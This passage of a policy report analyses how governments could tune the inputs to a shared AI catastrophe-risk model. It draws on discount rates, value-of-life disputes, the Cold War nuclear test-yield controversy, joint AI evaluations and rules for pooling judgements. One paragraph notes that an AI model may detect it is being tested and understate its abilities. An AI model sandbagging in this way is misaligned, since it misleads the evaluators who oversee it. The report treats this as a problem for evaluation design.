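The range is narrower for the states and periods that matter most in AI. The United States has about 4% of the world's people and China about 17%, so counting only their own citizens would divide the harm by about 25 for the United States and 6 for China. If the catastrophe were five years away, choosing a discount rate of 2% rather than 7% would change its value by a factor of 1.3. Discounting matters much more if a government also counts the people who would never be born because of extinction. If births continued at about 130 million a year, the people born over the next thousand years would outnumber those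 alive today by about 16 to 1. Discounted at 2%, all future births would count for about 6.5 billion people, fewer than are alive now.

The IPCC's 1995 *Summary for Policymakers* on the economics of climate change describes two main ways economists choose the discount rate. One adds people's impatience to an allowance for future generations being richer, and tends to give 0.5–3%. The other uses the return on long-term, low-risk investments, and gives 3–6%. Both make more sense for money than for lives, because an extra dollar matters less to a richer person, but a higher income doesn't make someone's death in 2076 any less bad. The IPCC concluded that the choice of rate is partly a question of values and would probably remain unresolved.

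### The 1995 dispute over the value of a life

In 1995, economists writing a chapter for the IPCC valued a life at $1.5 million in the richest countries and $100,000 in poorer ones, based on what people were willing and able to pay to avoid risk. In July, delegates from India, China, Brazil, Cuba and other countries vetoed a summary of the work, as the journalist Fred Pearce (1995) reported in *Global row over value of human life*. The delegates wanted one value for every life, preferably the higher one. India's environment minister, Kamal Nath, had already called the calculations "absurd and discriminatory".

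An invented case shows what was at stake. Suppose warming kills 1 million people in rich countries and 9 million in poor ones.

| Value of a life | Total harm | Share borne by poor countries |
|---|---|---|
| $1.5 million in rich countries, $100,000 in poor ones | $2.4 trillion | 38% |
| The average, $240,000, everywhere | $2.4 trillion | 90% |
| $1.5 million everywhere | $15 trillion | 90% |

Using the average value changes who appears to suffer. Using the rich-country value does the same and also multiplies the total by six. The economist David Pearce, who co-wrote the chapter, was therefore right to say that averaging would barely change the overall conclusions. He saw no scientific basis for applying the rich-country value to everyone.

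The chapter put the damage from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 1.5–2% of world output. Preventing the doubling by cutting emissions would have cost more than 2%, according to Aubrey Meyer of the Global Commons Institute, a campaign group. A modest increase in the value put on a life could therefore have made the damage larger than the cost. *A Recalculation of the Social Costs of Climate Change* (Meyer and Cooper, 1995) put the damage at 12–130% of world output. It valued every life at $1.5 million, but it also changed the assumed warming, added deaths from malaria and malnutrition, and altered several other inputs, so the gap between the two estimates doesn't show the effect of equal values alone.

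The objecting governments had an interest in a high figure, since many poor countries expected to suffer most from warming. But The Independent (1995) reported that Sir Crispin Tickell, the British prime minister's environment adviser, also called the calculations "ludicrous". According to a British ministerial answer in Hansard (1995), governments meeting in Montreal that October approved a revised summary that included reservations about unequal values. The approved text states that there is no consensus on how to value statistical lives or add them up across countries.

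The IPCC's next report described a compromise in which analysts can apply one average value to everyone for decisions that the international community makes together. One study put that value at about $1 million. Using one value is equivalent to weighting each dollar in inverse proportion to its owner's income, so $10 from someone earning $1,000 counts as much as $1,000 from someone earning $100,000.

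### The social cost of carbon

The United States has had a similar internal dispute over the social cost of carbon, which is the estimated damage, in dollars, from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Federal agencies have used it since 2008 to decide whether climate rules are worth their cost. The table draws on the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025), except for the 2% figure, which comes from *EPA Values for the social cost of greenhouse gases*.

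| Estimate | Whose harm counts | Discount rate | Damage per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama administration, 2010 | The world's | 2.5% | $50 |
| First Trump administration, 2019 | The United States' | 3% | $8 |
| First Trump administration, 2019 | The United States' | 7% | $1 |
| Biden administration, 2021 | The world's | 2.5% | $89 |
| Biden administration, 2023 | The world's | 2.5% | $140 |
| Biden administration, 2023 | The world's | 2% | $230 |
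| Biden administration, 2023 | The world's | 1.5% | $380 |

Scope and discounting don't explain the whole range, because the estimates use the prices of different years and the 2023 figures also reflect newer science. But within each set of estimates, changing the discount rate had a large effect. Raising it from 3% to 7% divided the 2019 figure by eight, and lowering it from 2.5% to 1.5% multiplied the 2023 figure by 2.7. The first Trump administration used models and assumptions similar to its predecessor's, so its much lower numbers came mainly from whose harm it counted and how heavily it discounted the future.

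The second Trump administration went further and stopped putting a dollar value on the harm. In May 2025, the head of the White House office that reviews regulations issued *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (Clark, 2025). It told agencies to consider greenhouse gases only where the law requires it, to count only domestic effects unless the law demands more, and not to convert the effects into money. Clark argued that the uncertainties, including the choice of discount rate, were too great and that dollar figures would mislead the public.

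The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did this in June 2025, when it proposed to repeal carbon limits for power plants. Its analysis put no price on the climate damage, as Chemnick (2025) reported in *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor*. The agency published a final rule repealing part of the limits on 17 September 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EPA Partially Repeals Power Plant Carbon Rules* (2026).

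Clark's uncertainties are real, but leaving a harm out of a cost-benefit total has the same effect as valuing it at zero. A state could do this with AI by arguing that nobody can price extinction and then approving a project on its economic benefits alone.

### How much risk growth is worth

Most disputes about L concern how bad a harm would be. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones instead asked how large a chance of extinction people should accept in return for the benefits of AI.

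In the simpler of the paper's two models, each year that society uses AI raises consumption by 10% and brings a 1% chance of killing everyone. Using AI for another year is worthwhile if the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, is below 10% ÷ 1%, or 10. In the United States that value is now about 6, because people value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year.

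The value of life rises as people get richer, because each extra dollar of consumption brings less satisfaction while another year of life brings more. How fast it rises depends on the curvature of utility, γ (gamma). The higher γ is, the faster the benefit of extra consumption shrinks.

When γ is 1, the value of life rises with the logarithm of consumption. To go from 6 to 10, the logarithm must rise by 4, so consumption must grow about 55-fold. That takes 40 years at 10% growth, and the chance of extinction over that time is 33%. When γ is 2, the value of life is 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to today's. It reaches 10 after 4.5 years, when c is 1.57, and the chance of extinction over that time is about 4%.

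The starting value of life matters too. The middle column of this table shows Jones's results, and the others show what the same formula gives for a lower and a higher value.

| Curvature (γ) | Acceptable risk if a year of life is worth 3 years' consumption | If it is worth 6 | If it is worth 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 33% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 4% | 1% |
| 3 | 5% | 2% | 0.5% |

The acceptable risk varies 100-fold across the table, although the danger of the technology is the same in every cell. If the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, the limit would be 5, which is below today's value of 6, so society should never start, whatever γ is.

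Curvature has such a large effect because utility has a ceiling when γ is above 1. With γ at 2, a year of today's American life scores 6 on the model's scale, and a year of infinite wealth scores 7. Gaining that 1 extra point does not justify a large risk of losing the 6. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) also found that a planner with realistic risk aversion would tolerate little existential risk, and that only utility without a ceiling could overturn this.

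In Jones's second model, society takes a single risk of extinction when it adopts AI, and AI can also lengthen lives. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth taking.

| What AI delivers if all goes well | γ close to 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10% growth, and death rates halve | 57% | 29% | 27% |
| Unlimited consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
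| The same, with more weight on the future | 91% | 3.1% | 0.9% |
| Unlimited consumption, and death rates halve | 95% | 30% | 27% |
| The same, with more weight on the future | 99% | 91% | 91% |

Medical progress makes a large difference because it saves lives, as avoiding extinction does, so its value doesn't shrink as people get richer. A frontrunner could therefore raise the risk it calls acceptable from 5% to 29% by assuming AI will cure enough diseases to double life expectancy.

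Giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk. If AI only makes people richer, the extra weight lowers it, because more is at stake. If AI also halves death rates, the same weight raises it to about 90%, because every later generation would live longer. A party that appeals to future generations should have to state what it assumes about AI's effect on death rates.

That 90% is not a good reason to take such a gamble. The model treats the certain death of a tenth of humanity as no worse than a one-in-ten chance that everyone dies, and Jones accepts that many people would disagree. It also leaves out the option of waiting until safety research has reduced the risk, which might secure most of the medical benefit with much less risk.

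The choice of γ isn't completely free. Economists mostly use values above 1, and Jones finds the results at γ = 1 unappealing because they would justify almost any gamble for unlimited wealth. But Jones (2025) suggests in slides, next to the 33% result, that entrepreneurs may not be very risk averse, and the model implies that poorer people would accept more risk than richer ones in return for growth. A company's founders, its own government and a poorer neighbouring country could therefore give honest answers that differ several-fold.

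A later paper takes AI's development as given and asks what society should pay to make it safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the $10 million or so at which US agencies value a life. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. In the main case, the risk of extinction is 1% over ten years and spending can remove at most half of it. The best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year:

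| Value judgement | Best spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| A life is worth $10 million | 15.8% |
| A life is worth $15 million | 20.2% |
| A life is worth $10 million, and one future generation counts | 29.5% |

The result doesn't depend on concern for people not yet born, so a government can't dismiss it by saying that its duty is only to people alive now. Other inputs matter too. In a third of 10 million simulations, the best level of spending was zero, mostly because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. A party that wants to avoid paying for safety can argue that the money wouldn't help, without disputing the value of life.

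### How large a catastrophe has to be

Laws and surveys set very different minimum sizes for a catastrophe. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 covers incidents in which an AI model contributes to a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's control. New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, and later amendments brought it closer to California's law. The table compares the two laws with two of the expert surveys used to estimate p.

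| Source | Smallest harm that counts | Implied price of a life |
|---|---|---|
| California's law | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | $20 million |
| New York's bill, as first passed | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | $10 million |
| Experts on 24 risks, 2026 | Over a million deaths, or a loss of over $100 billion | $100,000 |
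| Forecasting Research Institute panel, 2026 | Over 10% of humanity killed (about 800 million people) | None |

The last column divides the financial limit by the number of people. It is only a rough guide, because the two laws also count injuries and nobody designed the limits as prices. Still, any definition that accepts either deaths or dollars implies an exchange rate between them, and the rates here differ 200-fold.

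The state laws set low limits for harm because they mainly require developers to plan for and report dangers, not to halt projects. A panel deciding whether to stop a project might reasonably want a higher limit. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of causing an incident that meets California's definition, a 1% chance of killing a million people and a 0.1% chance of killing a tenth of humanity. A laggard could accurately quote the 10%, and a frontrunner the 0.1%. If the panel's risk threshold were 0.5%, the project would exceed it under either of the first two definitions of harm but not under the third.

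The wording of a definition affects which harms count, as does the size of its threshold. California's definition requires the harm to come from a single incident, so it could miss a gradual loss of control in which no one event kills 50 people.

There is no agreed way to choose the limit. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts about several kinds of threshold, including ones that combine the probability and severity of harm. Most agreed that thresholds should be justified, but they did not agree on how.

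### A common value or national ones

The best argument for a common value is that an AI catastrophe could kill people in countries that had no say in the project. Suppose a project is worth $2 trillion to a state with 4% of the world's people and would cause $10 trillion in expected harm worldwide. If the state counts only its own share of the harm, $400 billion, it goes ahead, and the world loses an expected $8 trillion. If every state correctly followed this reasoning, all of them could end up worse off. Supporters of a global social cost of carbon add that harm abroad affects a country's own citizens, and that counting other countries' losses may encourage their governments to do the same, though sceptics doubt they would.

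The argument for national values is that governments answer to their own citizens, and people in some countries can afford less than people in others. A poor country that had to value safety at American prices might spend money on AI safeguards that its people would rather spend on clinics. David Pearce defended the 1995 figures in Times Higher Education, saying that people value risks differently according to their incomes. Pearce argued that valuing everyone equally would end with "all our national income" going to life-saving.

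Pearce's argument is stronger when people are choosing how much to pay for their own safety than when someone else creates the danger. Meyer and Cooper argued that harm imposed by others should be valued at the compensation its victims would accept, which a low income doesn't limit. A frontier AI project imposes its risk on other countries, so a joint panel has good reason to use a common value. National values are still suitable for deciding how much each country spends on protecting itself. The IPCC later described a similar division.

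Whichever value a party uses, publishing it does less damage than hiding it, because others can then check it. Critics could recalculate the 1995 estimates because the economists had published the prices they used. When President Trump said in February 2026 that repealing vehicle emissions standards would save $1.3 trillion, reporters could compare the claim with the government's published analysis. That analysis put the costs at from hundreds of billions of dollars to more than $1.4 trillion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Says Climate Repeal Saves $1.3 Trillion. EPA Math Differs* (2026).

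Less visible changes are harder to challenge. The Environmental Data and Governance Initiative's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* describes how the EPA told staff on its website to enter new discount rates by hand in a tool whose default was still 2%. Nearly ten months after the executive order behind the change, the agency had not asked for peer review or public comment.

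Publishing the values has drawbacks. The published prices deadlocked the 1995 meeting, and a published number can also hide the choice behind it. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Social Cost of Carbon Is Gone* argues that pressure to produce solid-looking figures kept officials from facing their disagreement about future generations. This is a good objection to publishing a single figure, but a weaker one to publishing a table of results under several discount rates and both scopes, because the table lets readers see how much of the answer comes from the values.

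### Grade

| Question | Size of the physical harm | Value put on it |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone measure it now? | Partly: researchers can estimate deaths and losses for a specified scenario | No: it is a value judgement |
| Can an outsider measure it? | Partly: outsiders can make their own estimates if the scenario is public | No: they can only check the arithmetic |
| Does the measurement concern the quantity in the model? | Partly: past disasters are a stand-in for something much larger | No: what people pay to avoid small risks doesn't show what humanity's survival is worth |
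| Would a false value come to light in time? | No: the true toll would appear only after the catastrophe | No: no event could show it to be false |

States can choose the severity they enter in the model. Better science would narrow the estimate of physical harm, but not the value put on that harm. An examiner can still detect when a party is inconsistent. A government that values a life at $10 million in its road-safety rules and $1 million in its AI submission should have to explain the difference. The same applies to a government that uses a 2% discount rate when it seeks money for defence and a 7% rate when it assesses its own AI project.

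## Setting the numbers so that tuning gains little

After catching a government in an inconsistency, the panel still has to choose a value for each input. It can do so in ways that leave a state little to gain from tuning its figures. The best rule for choosing depends on what the input is based on.

| What lies behind the input | Rule | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Something both sides can measure | Measure it jointly | How capable a public model is |
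| Records that one party holds | Have a common body check them | How many safety trials a developer ran |
| Judgement | Limit any one state's influence on the combined figure | Misalignment in future systems |
| A value | Publish the result under each state's value | How much weight foreigners' deaths get |

### The 150-kiloton dispute

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Both countries said they were complying from 1976, although the US Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990. Between those years, the United States repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of breaking the limit, and these accusations depended largely on one input.

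American analysts estimated the size (yield) of Soviet explosions from seismic waves. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, give the general formula:

magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + correction

The values of A and B came from earlier explosions, mainly in Nevada. Hot rock under Nevada weakens seismic waves, so an explosion in Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union did much of its testing, sends out a stronger signal than an equal one in Nevada. Without a correction, the formula overestimates the size of Soviet tests. The United States had seen this problem in 1965, when it set off an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska and the Nevada formula gave an estimate of 300 kilotons.

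In 1977, a US Air Force scientific panel agreed unanimously that estimates of Soviet tests needed a correction, but recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, because it wanted to be fairly sure of not underestimating a Soviet test. Magnitude is a logarithmic scale, so half a correction can leave a large error. Half the correction that the Alaskan test needed would still have put an 80-kiloton test at about 155 kilotons, over the limit.

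From 1981, American administrations called Soviet violations "likely". According to the Geophysical Institute's *Nuclear Test Detection*, people who alleged cheating estimated the yields at 260 to 800 kilotons, while the seismologists Lynn Sykes and Ines Cifuentes estimated that the seven largest tests were close to 150 kilotons.

The Air Force panel had a reason to be cautious, but it hid that caution in an input, and officials then treated the output as evidence of cheating. A panel assessing AI should use its best estimate for each input and put any safety margin in the risk threshold, where everyone can see it.

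Officials also misused the measurement error. The seismic method was accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of readings for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300. Defence officials told Congress that a test measured at 150 might therefore really be 300. But a 300-kiloton test had less than a 1-in-40 chance of measuring 150 or below, and a similar chance of measuring over 600, so the Soviet Union couldn't count on the error working in its favour.

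The treaty required both countries, once they had ratified it, to exchange the yields of two past tests from each distinct testing area. Those yields would show how large the correction should be. The United States didn't ratify, so the exchange didn't happen until June 1988. Later that year the two countries held the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each set off an explosion at its own site with the other's scientists present. Lewis (2007), in *Seismology, Schmeizology*, recounts that analysis of the experiment supported the lower estimates of past Soviet tests. Sykes, who co-wrote that analysis, had defended those estimates for years, but the US government also softened its position. Its 1990 report said only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had been over the limit.

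The experiment also showed how joint measurement can go wrong. The Americans preferred an on-site method, in which the blast crushes a cable in a nearby hole and the speed of crushing indicates the yield. An error of one metre in the distance to the cable could change the estimate by about 50 kilotons. The method put the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, an apparent violation. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismometers had measured 140 kilotons, the planned yield. Neither government treated the higher estimate as a breach, because the excess was well within the method's error.

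A state can also push for the measurement that suits its policy. The cable method works only for announced explosions at a prepared site, so it can't verify compliance with a complete test ban, which the Reagan administration opposed. The administration also refused to publish the yields that the Soviet Union had supplied, although the Soviets had reportedly permitted their release. Van der Vink and Paine wanted a test ban, and Paine's employer had sued for the data, so their account of the administration's motives needs support from other sources. Frank Gaffney provided some in 1988, just after leaving the Pentagon, when he wrote that people in the government saw the cable method's limitations as virtues.

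For AI, the panel should therefore settle the test method before a dispute arises and require both sides to release the raw results. It should also decide how to treat a reading slightly over the limit. The 1974 treaty allowed for one or two slight, unintended breaches a year.

### Testing the same AI model in several countries

Government AI institutes have begun to test the same models together. In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports their scores.

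| Test | Singapore | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, first comparison | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| School mathematics, after joint checks | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Reading comprehension | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

The mathematics scores differed because the institutes had set different limits on answer length and extracted the final answers differently. They discovered this by sharing code and reading the transcripts together. If this had been a test of safeguards, Singapore's correction would have cut the miss rate from 10.1% to 3.8%, and the estimated risk in the reference model by a factor of 2.7.

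The reading scores differed because the institutes had deliberately written different prompts. The American team told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining its instructions, while the other two gave basic instructions. None of the three scores is wrong, so sharing code can't reconcile them. A developer that wanted its system to look weak could use the basic prompt and report the result truthfully. The panel has to specify how hard testers should try, or ask for results at several levels of effort.

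A later exercise, described in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), tested more of these choices, this time on AI agents. The British, Australian and EU testers ran two models on two sets of hacking tasks, changing one setting at a time. Most settings made little difference. Changing the prompt or removing a tool had no significant effect, and doubling the amount of text a model could process on a task barely helped. Making the output more random lowered one model's success rate but not the other's. The choice of task set mattered most, so a panel with little time should settle that before the prompts.

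The reported success rate also depends on how testers count successes. On the easier task set, one model solved 57% of the tasks in some attempts but not in others, and the other model did so on 49%. A party could report either the average success rate or the share of tasks solved at least once in ten attempts, which would be much higher.

Scoring is harder still when nobody can check an answer automatically. In another part of the exercise, on fraud and leaks of private information, people and AI judges disagreed in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the language and the judge, about whether an agent had behaved safely. The AI judges were usually more lenient, so a developer that uses a model to grade its safety tests may get a higher s than one that pays people to do it.

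Joint tests of AI will settle less than the 1988 explosions did, partly because each new AI model needs new measurements. The rock under Kazakhstan stays the same, so one good calibration could serve for later tests. Unlike a bomb, an AI model may also be able to tell it is being tested and understate its abilities. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, call for evaluations that still work when this happens. If a model understates its abilities in every country's laboratory, the testers will agree on an estimate that is too low.

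The network also lacks China, one of the two leading AI powers, though its ten members include the United States and the European Union (UK AISI, 2026). It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), and in July it issued a best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The Paris Declaration, in the text from the Government of the Netherlands, gives the network a possible role in making results comparable between countries.

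Agreeing on methods doesn't commit anyone to the conclusion. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024) says assessments should be reproducible as far as possible, but leaves each member free to adapt them and to make its own trade-offs between risk and benefit.

### Checking the data that states supply

European governments faced a similar problem with acid rain. Each country held the best data on its own power stations and farms, and those data would affect how much pollution it had to cut. From 1983 the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna, built a model called RAINS. It traced pollution from its sources to the forests and lakes it damaged, and calculated the cheapest way to reduce the damage.

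In 1994, 33 governments signed an agreement on sulphur emissions based on one of the RAINS model's scenarios. Negotiators had been considering a 60% cut for every country. The scenario instead assigned larger cuts where they were cheap or would protect sensitive land, which saved several billion euros a year, according to *How Science and Policy Combined to Combat Air Pollution Problems* (Hordijk and Amann, 2007).

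That approach gave a country a reason to exaggerate its costs. The model left less room for this by using the same performance and investment cost for a given piece of pollution equipment everywhere in Europe. Countries could still argue about local conditions such as wages, fuel and the size of their boilers. An AI panel could similarly give the same type of safeguard the same s in every project, unless a developer has test results, checked independently, that show a different value.

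Hordijk and Amann give several reasons why governments trusted RAINS. The researchers came from many countries and didn't represent them, and scientific bodies in East and West funded their institute, IIASA. IIASA also went through all the input data with each country in bilateral meetings, and put the model and its data online. Hordijk and Amann ran the work, so they have reason to give it generous credit, but UN documents from the negotiations show that the checks were used.

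UNECE's *Integrated Assessment Modelling* (1998), from the UN body that hosted the talks, prints national emission figures beside IIASA's estimates. For nitrogen oxides in 1990, Germany reported 2,654 thousand tonnes and IIASA estimated 2,662. For ammonia, Belarus reported 4 thousand tonnes and IIASA estimated 219. Anyone reading the table could see that the Belarusian figure needed explaining, though the gap doesn't show that Belarus was cheating, since it may have counted only some sources. IIASA used national data to improve its estimates wherever countries had documented the data well. It couldn't use an energy forecast from Italy because the figures were inconsistent.

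A second model, from Imperial College London, ran alongside RAINS. It used IIASA's cost estimates (UNECE, 1999), so comparing the two models couldn't have revealed an error in those estimates. An AI panel that commissions a second risk model should check where that model's inputs come from.

The negotiators also adopted one scenario as a guide without binding themselves to its emission limits. This made each input matter less, because a country that disliked its result could still bargain over the final limit. But bargaining can undo the work of checking the data. For AI, states would have less reason to tune the inputs if a panel's result were only advisory, but a frontrunner could ignore that result.

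In later reviews using the successor to RAINS, experts could reconcile most figures for past emissions, but countries continued to disagree about how far they could reduce future emissions. Similarly, a common body for AI could probably establish how many safety trials a developer ran and how many failed, but not how well the safeguards of 2030 will work.

A body checking claims about AI would also have less to compare them against. IIASA could test a country's claims against its fuel use and livestock numbers, whereas an AI company may hold the only copies of the model and its test logs. The body would need access to both, and it couldn't publish everything it saw. It would have to repeat its reviews for each major model.

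No existing institution combines these features. NAAIMES consists of national bodies, and NIST (2026), the US standards agency, says the American member will continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" there. The Singapore Consensus comes closer to IIASA's mixture of people. It had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of leading American and Chinese AI companies, who took part as individuals. But it sets research priorities and doesn't examine anyone's data.

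### Combining judgements

Some inputs will still rest on judgement after testing and checking, and the panel has to combine the states' figures. Suppose three states submit the low-risk, middle and high-risk values from the reference model's worked example, which give risks of 0.045%, 1% and 12.8%. The table compares four ways of combining them and shows what happens if one state exaggerates its p.

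| Pooling rule | Original figures | High state raises p from 0.4 to 0.9 | Low state cuts p from 0.1 to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of each input, then multiply | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Mean of each input, then multiply | 1.7% | 2.8% | 1.4% |
| Mean of the three results | 4.6% | 9.9% | 4.6% |
| Geometric mean of the three results | 0.8% | 1.1% | 0.4% |

A state can gain by exaggerating upwards if the mean of the results is used, while the geometric mean is more sensitive to low figures. If the low state submitted a p of zero, the geometric mean would be zero whatever the others submitted, so one state could approve the project on its own. The median doesn't change in either case. With a risk threshold of 1.5%, the project would pass under the median and the geometric mean and fail under the other two.

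More generally, exaggerating doesn't help a state when the panel takes the median and states have what economists call single-peaked preferences, meaning that each has a preferred value for an input and likes the panel's figure less the further it is from that value in either direction. Suppose the high state would like p to be 0.4, and the median is 0.2. Submitting 0.9 instead of 0.4 changes nothing, and submitting 0.15 moves the median to 0.15, further from what the state wants, so it can't do better than submit 0.4.

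In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin identified all the rules with this property that treat every party alike and use only the parties' preferred values. Each rule takes the median of the submissions and some extra values fixed in advance. The extra values are useful when only two states take part, as in talks between the United States and China. A panel of outside experts could fix a third value, say 0.25, before the states submit theirs. If one state then submits a p of 0.1 and the other 0.4, the median is the experts' 0.25. If both states submit values above the experts' figure, or both below it, the median is the submission closer to that figure. Neither state would gain by exaggerating, though both would have good reason to argue about the choice of experts.

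The theorem is about the value a state wants the panel to use, which may differ from the value it believes. Under the median rule, a state can't gain by submitting a value more extreme than the one it wants, but it can still hide what it believes. If a frontrunner's own analysts put p at 20% but the state wants the panel to use 5%, the median gives it no reason to submit 20%.

A bloc of states can also control the median. Any five of nine states decide it if they submit the same figure, and in the three-state example two are enough. If the middle state copied the low state's figures, the result would fall from 1% to 0.045%. Moulin's theorem assumes that each state cares only about the panel's figure, but an ally may care more about keeping the frontrunner's military protection. The panel therefore has to decide who may submit figures before states start recruiting allies.

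Because the model multiplies its inputs, the value a state wants for one input can depend on the others. Suppose the middle state thinks the overall risk is 1% and wants the panel to reach that figure. If the other inputs keep their middle values, it wants p to be 0.2. But if the other two states both put safeguard efficacy at 50%, the median s falls to 50%, and a p of 0.08 would bring the result back to 1%. The middle state therefore has a reason to guess the other submissions and adjust its own. A state that wants the lowest possible risk estimate doesn't need to guess, since a low p always helps it.

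Taking the median of each input separately can even produce a result that every state rejects. Suppose three states each use the middle value for every input except one. The first puts p at 0.1, the second puts s at 0.95 and the third puts d at 0.3. Their overall risks are 0.5%, 0.25% and 0.6%, so all three think the project meets a limit of 0.7%. But two of the three states use the middle value for each input, so the medians give a risk of 1%, which is above the limit.

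The panel could avoid both problems by taking the median of the states' overall results, but a state could then more easily submit a convenient result without defending the inputs behind it. It seems best to require states to submit every input, publish both medians, and decide beforehand which one to use.

The median can ignore a correct warning. If the three original sets of figures were equally likely to be right, the expected risk would be 4.6%, not 1%. The ordinary average of the results is the better guide when submissions are honest, but the median is safer when they may not be. A panel that uses the median could compensate by setting a lower risk threshold.

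### Showing what each state's values imply

Pooling makes less sense for values, because a state that counts only its own citizens' deaths hasn't made an error that other states' figures might cancel out. The panel can instead calculate the result under each state's values and show where the decision changes.

Suppose a project is worth $100 billion and carries a 1% risk of the invented catastrophe, which would kill 10 million people 50 years from now. A state that counts everyone and discounts at 2% values the catastrophe at $37 trillion, so the expected harm is $370 billion and the project fails. At a discount rate of 7%, the expected harm is $34 billion and the project passes. At either rate, it also passes for a state that has 1% of the world's people and counts only its own citizens.

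The project breaks even if the catastrophe's harm is valued at $10 trillion, which is $100 billion divided by 1%. States then only have to agree on whether the harm is above or below $10 trillion, not on an exact figure. Sometimes they can agree on a single value. RAINS, for example, discounted the cost of pollution equipment at 4% in every country, although that was a much easier question than how to value deaths.

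If the states' results fall on both sides of the break-even point, publishing them all can't settle the decision, because each government would quote the row that suits it. The panel needs a fallback, such as comparing the probability of the catastrophe with a risk threshold.

### Fixing inputs before anyone sees the result

All of these rules work better if the panel adopts them before it knows whom they will help. The institutes that tested Llama discussed registering their experiments in advance, and the network's joint statement says governments can define their risk tolerance beforehand. A panel could work in this order:

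1. Define the catastrophe, the period, the dangerous capability and the attacker.
2. Choose the model's structure, the tests and the pooling rule.
3. Set the risk threshold.
4. Collect every state's figures at the same time, sealed.
5. Open them, run the model once and publish everything.

Sealed submissions make fine adjustments harder. A state that knows the project is estimated at 1.1% against a limit of 1% can look for a small, defensible change that brings the estimate under the limit. If it doesn't know the other submissions, it can't tell how large a change it needs. Fixing the offence–defence term and the definition of the catastrophe before anyone knows which project will be assessed first helps even more, because both apply to every state's project.

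This won't stop a state from shading every figure in a convenient direction, because the reference model shows which direction that is. States can also estimate what their rivals will submit from those rivals' past statements.

Fixed inputs also go out of date. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four to seven months, a capability figure fixed a year ago is about two to three doublings behind. The panel has to allow revisions, but a state that dislikes the result will then look for new evidence in its own favour. As a safeguard, the panel can set revision dates in advance and allow an earlier revision only for evidence that meets a standard it has already written down. When an input changes, the panel should publish the result under both the old and new values, to show how much of the change in estimated risk came from the revision.
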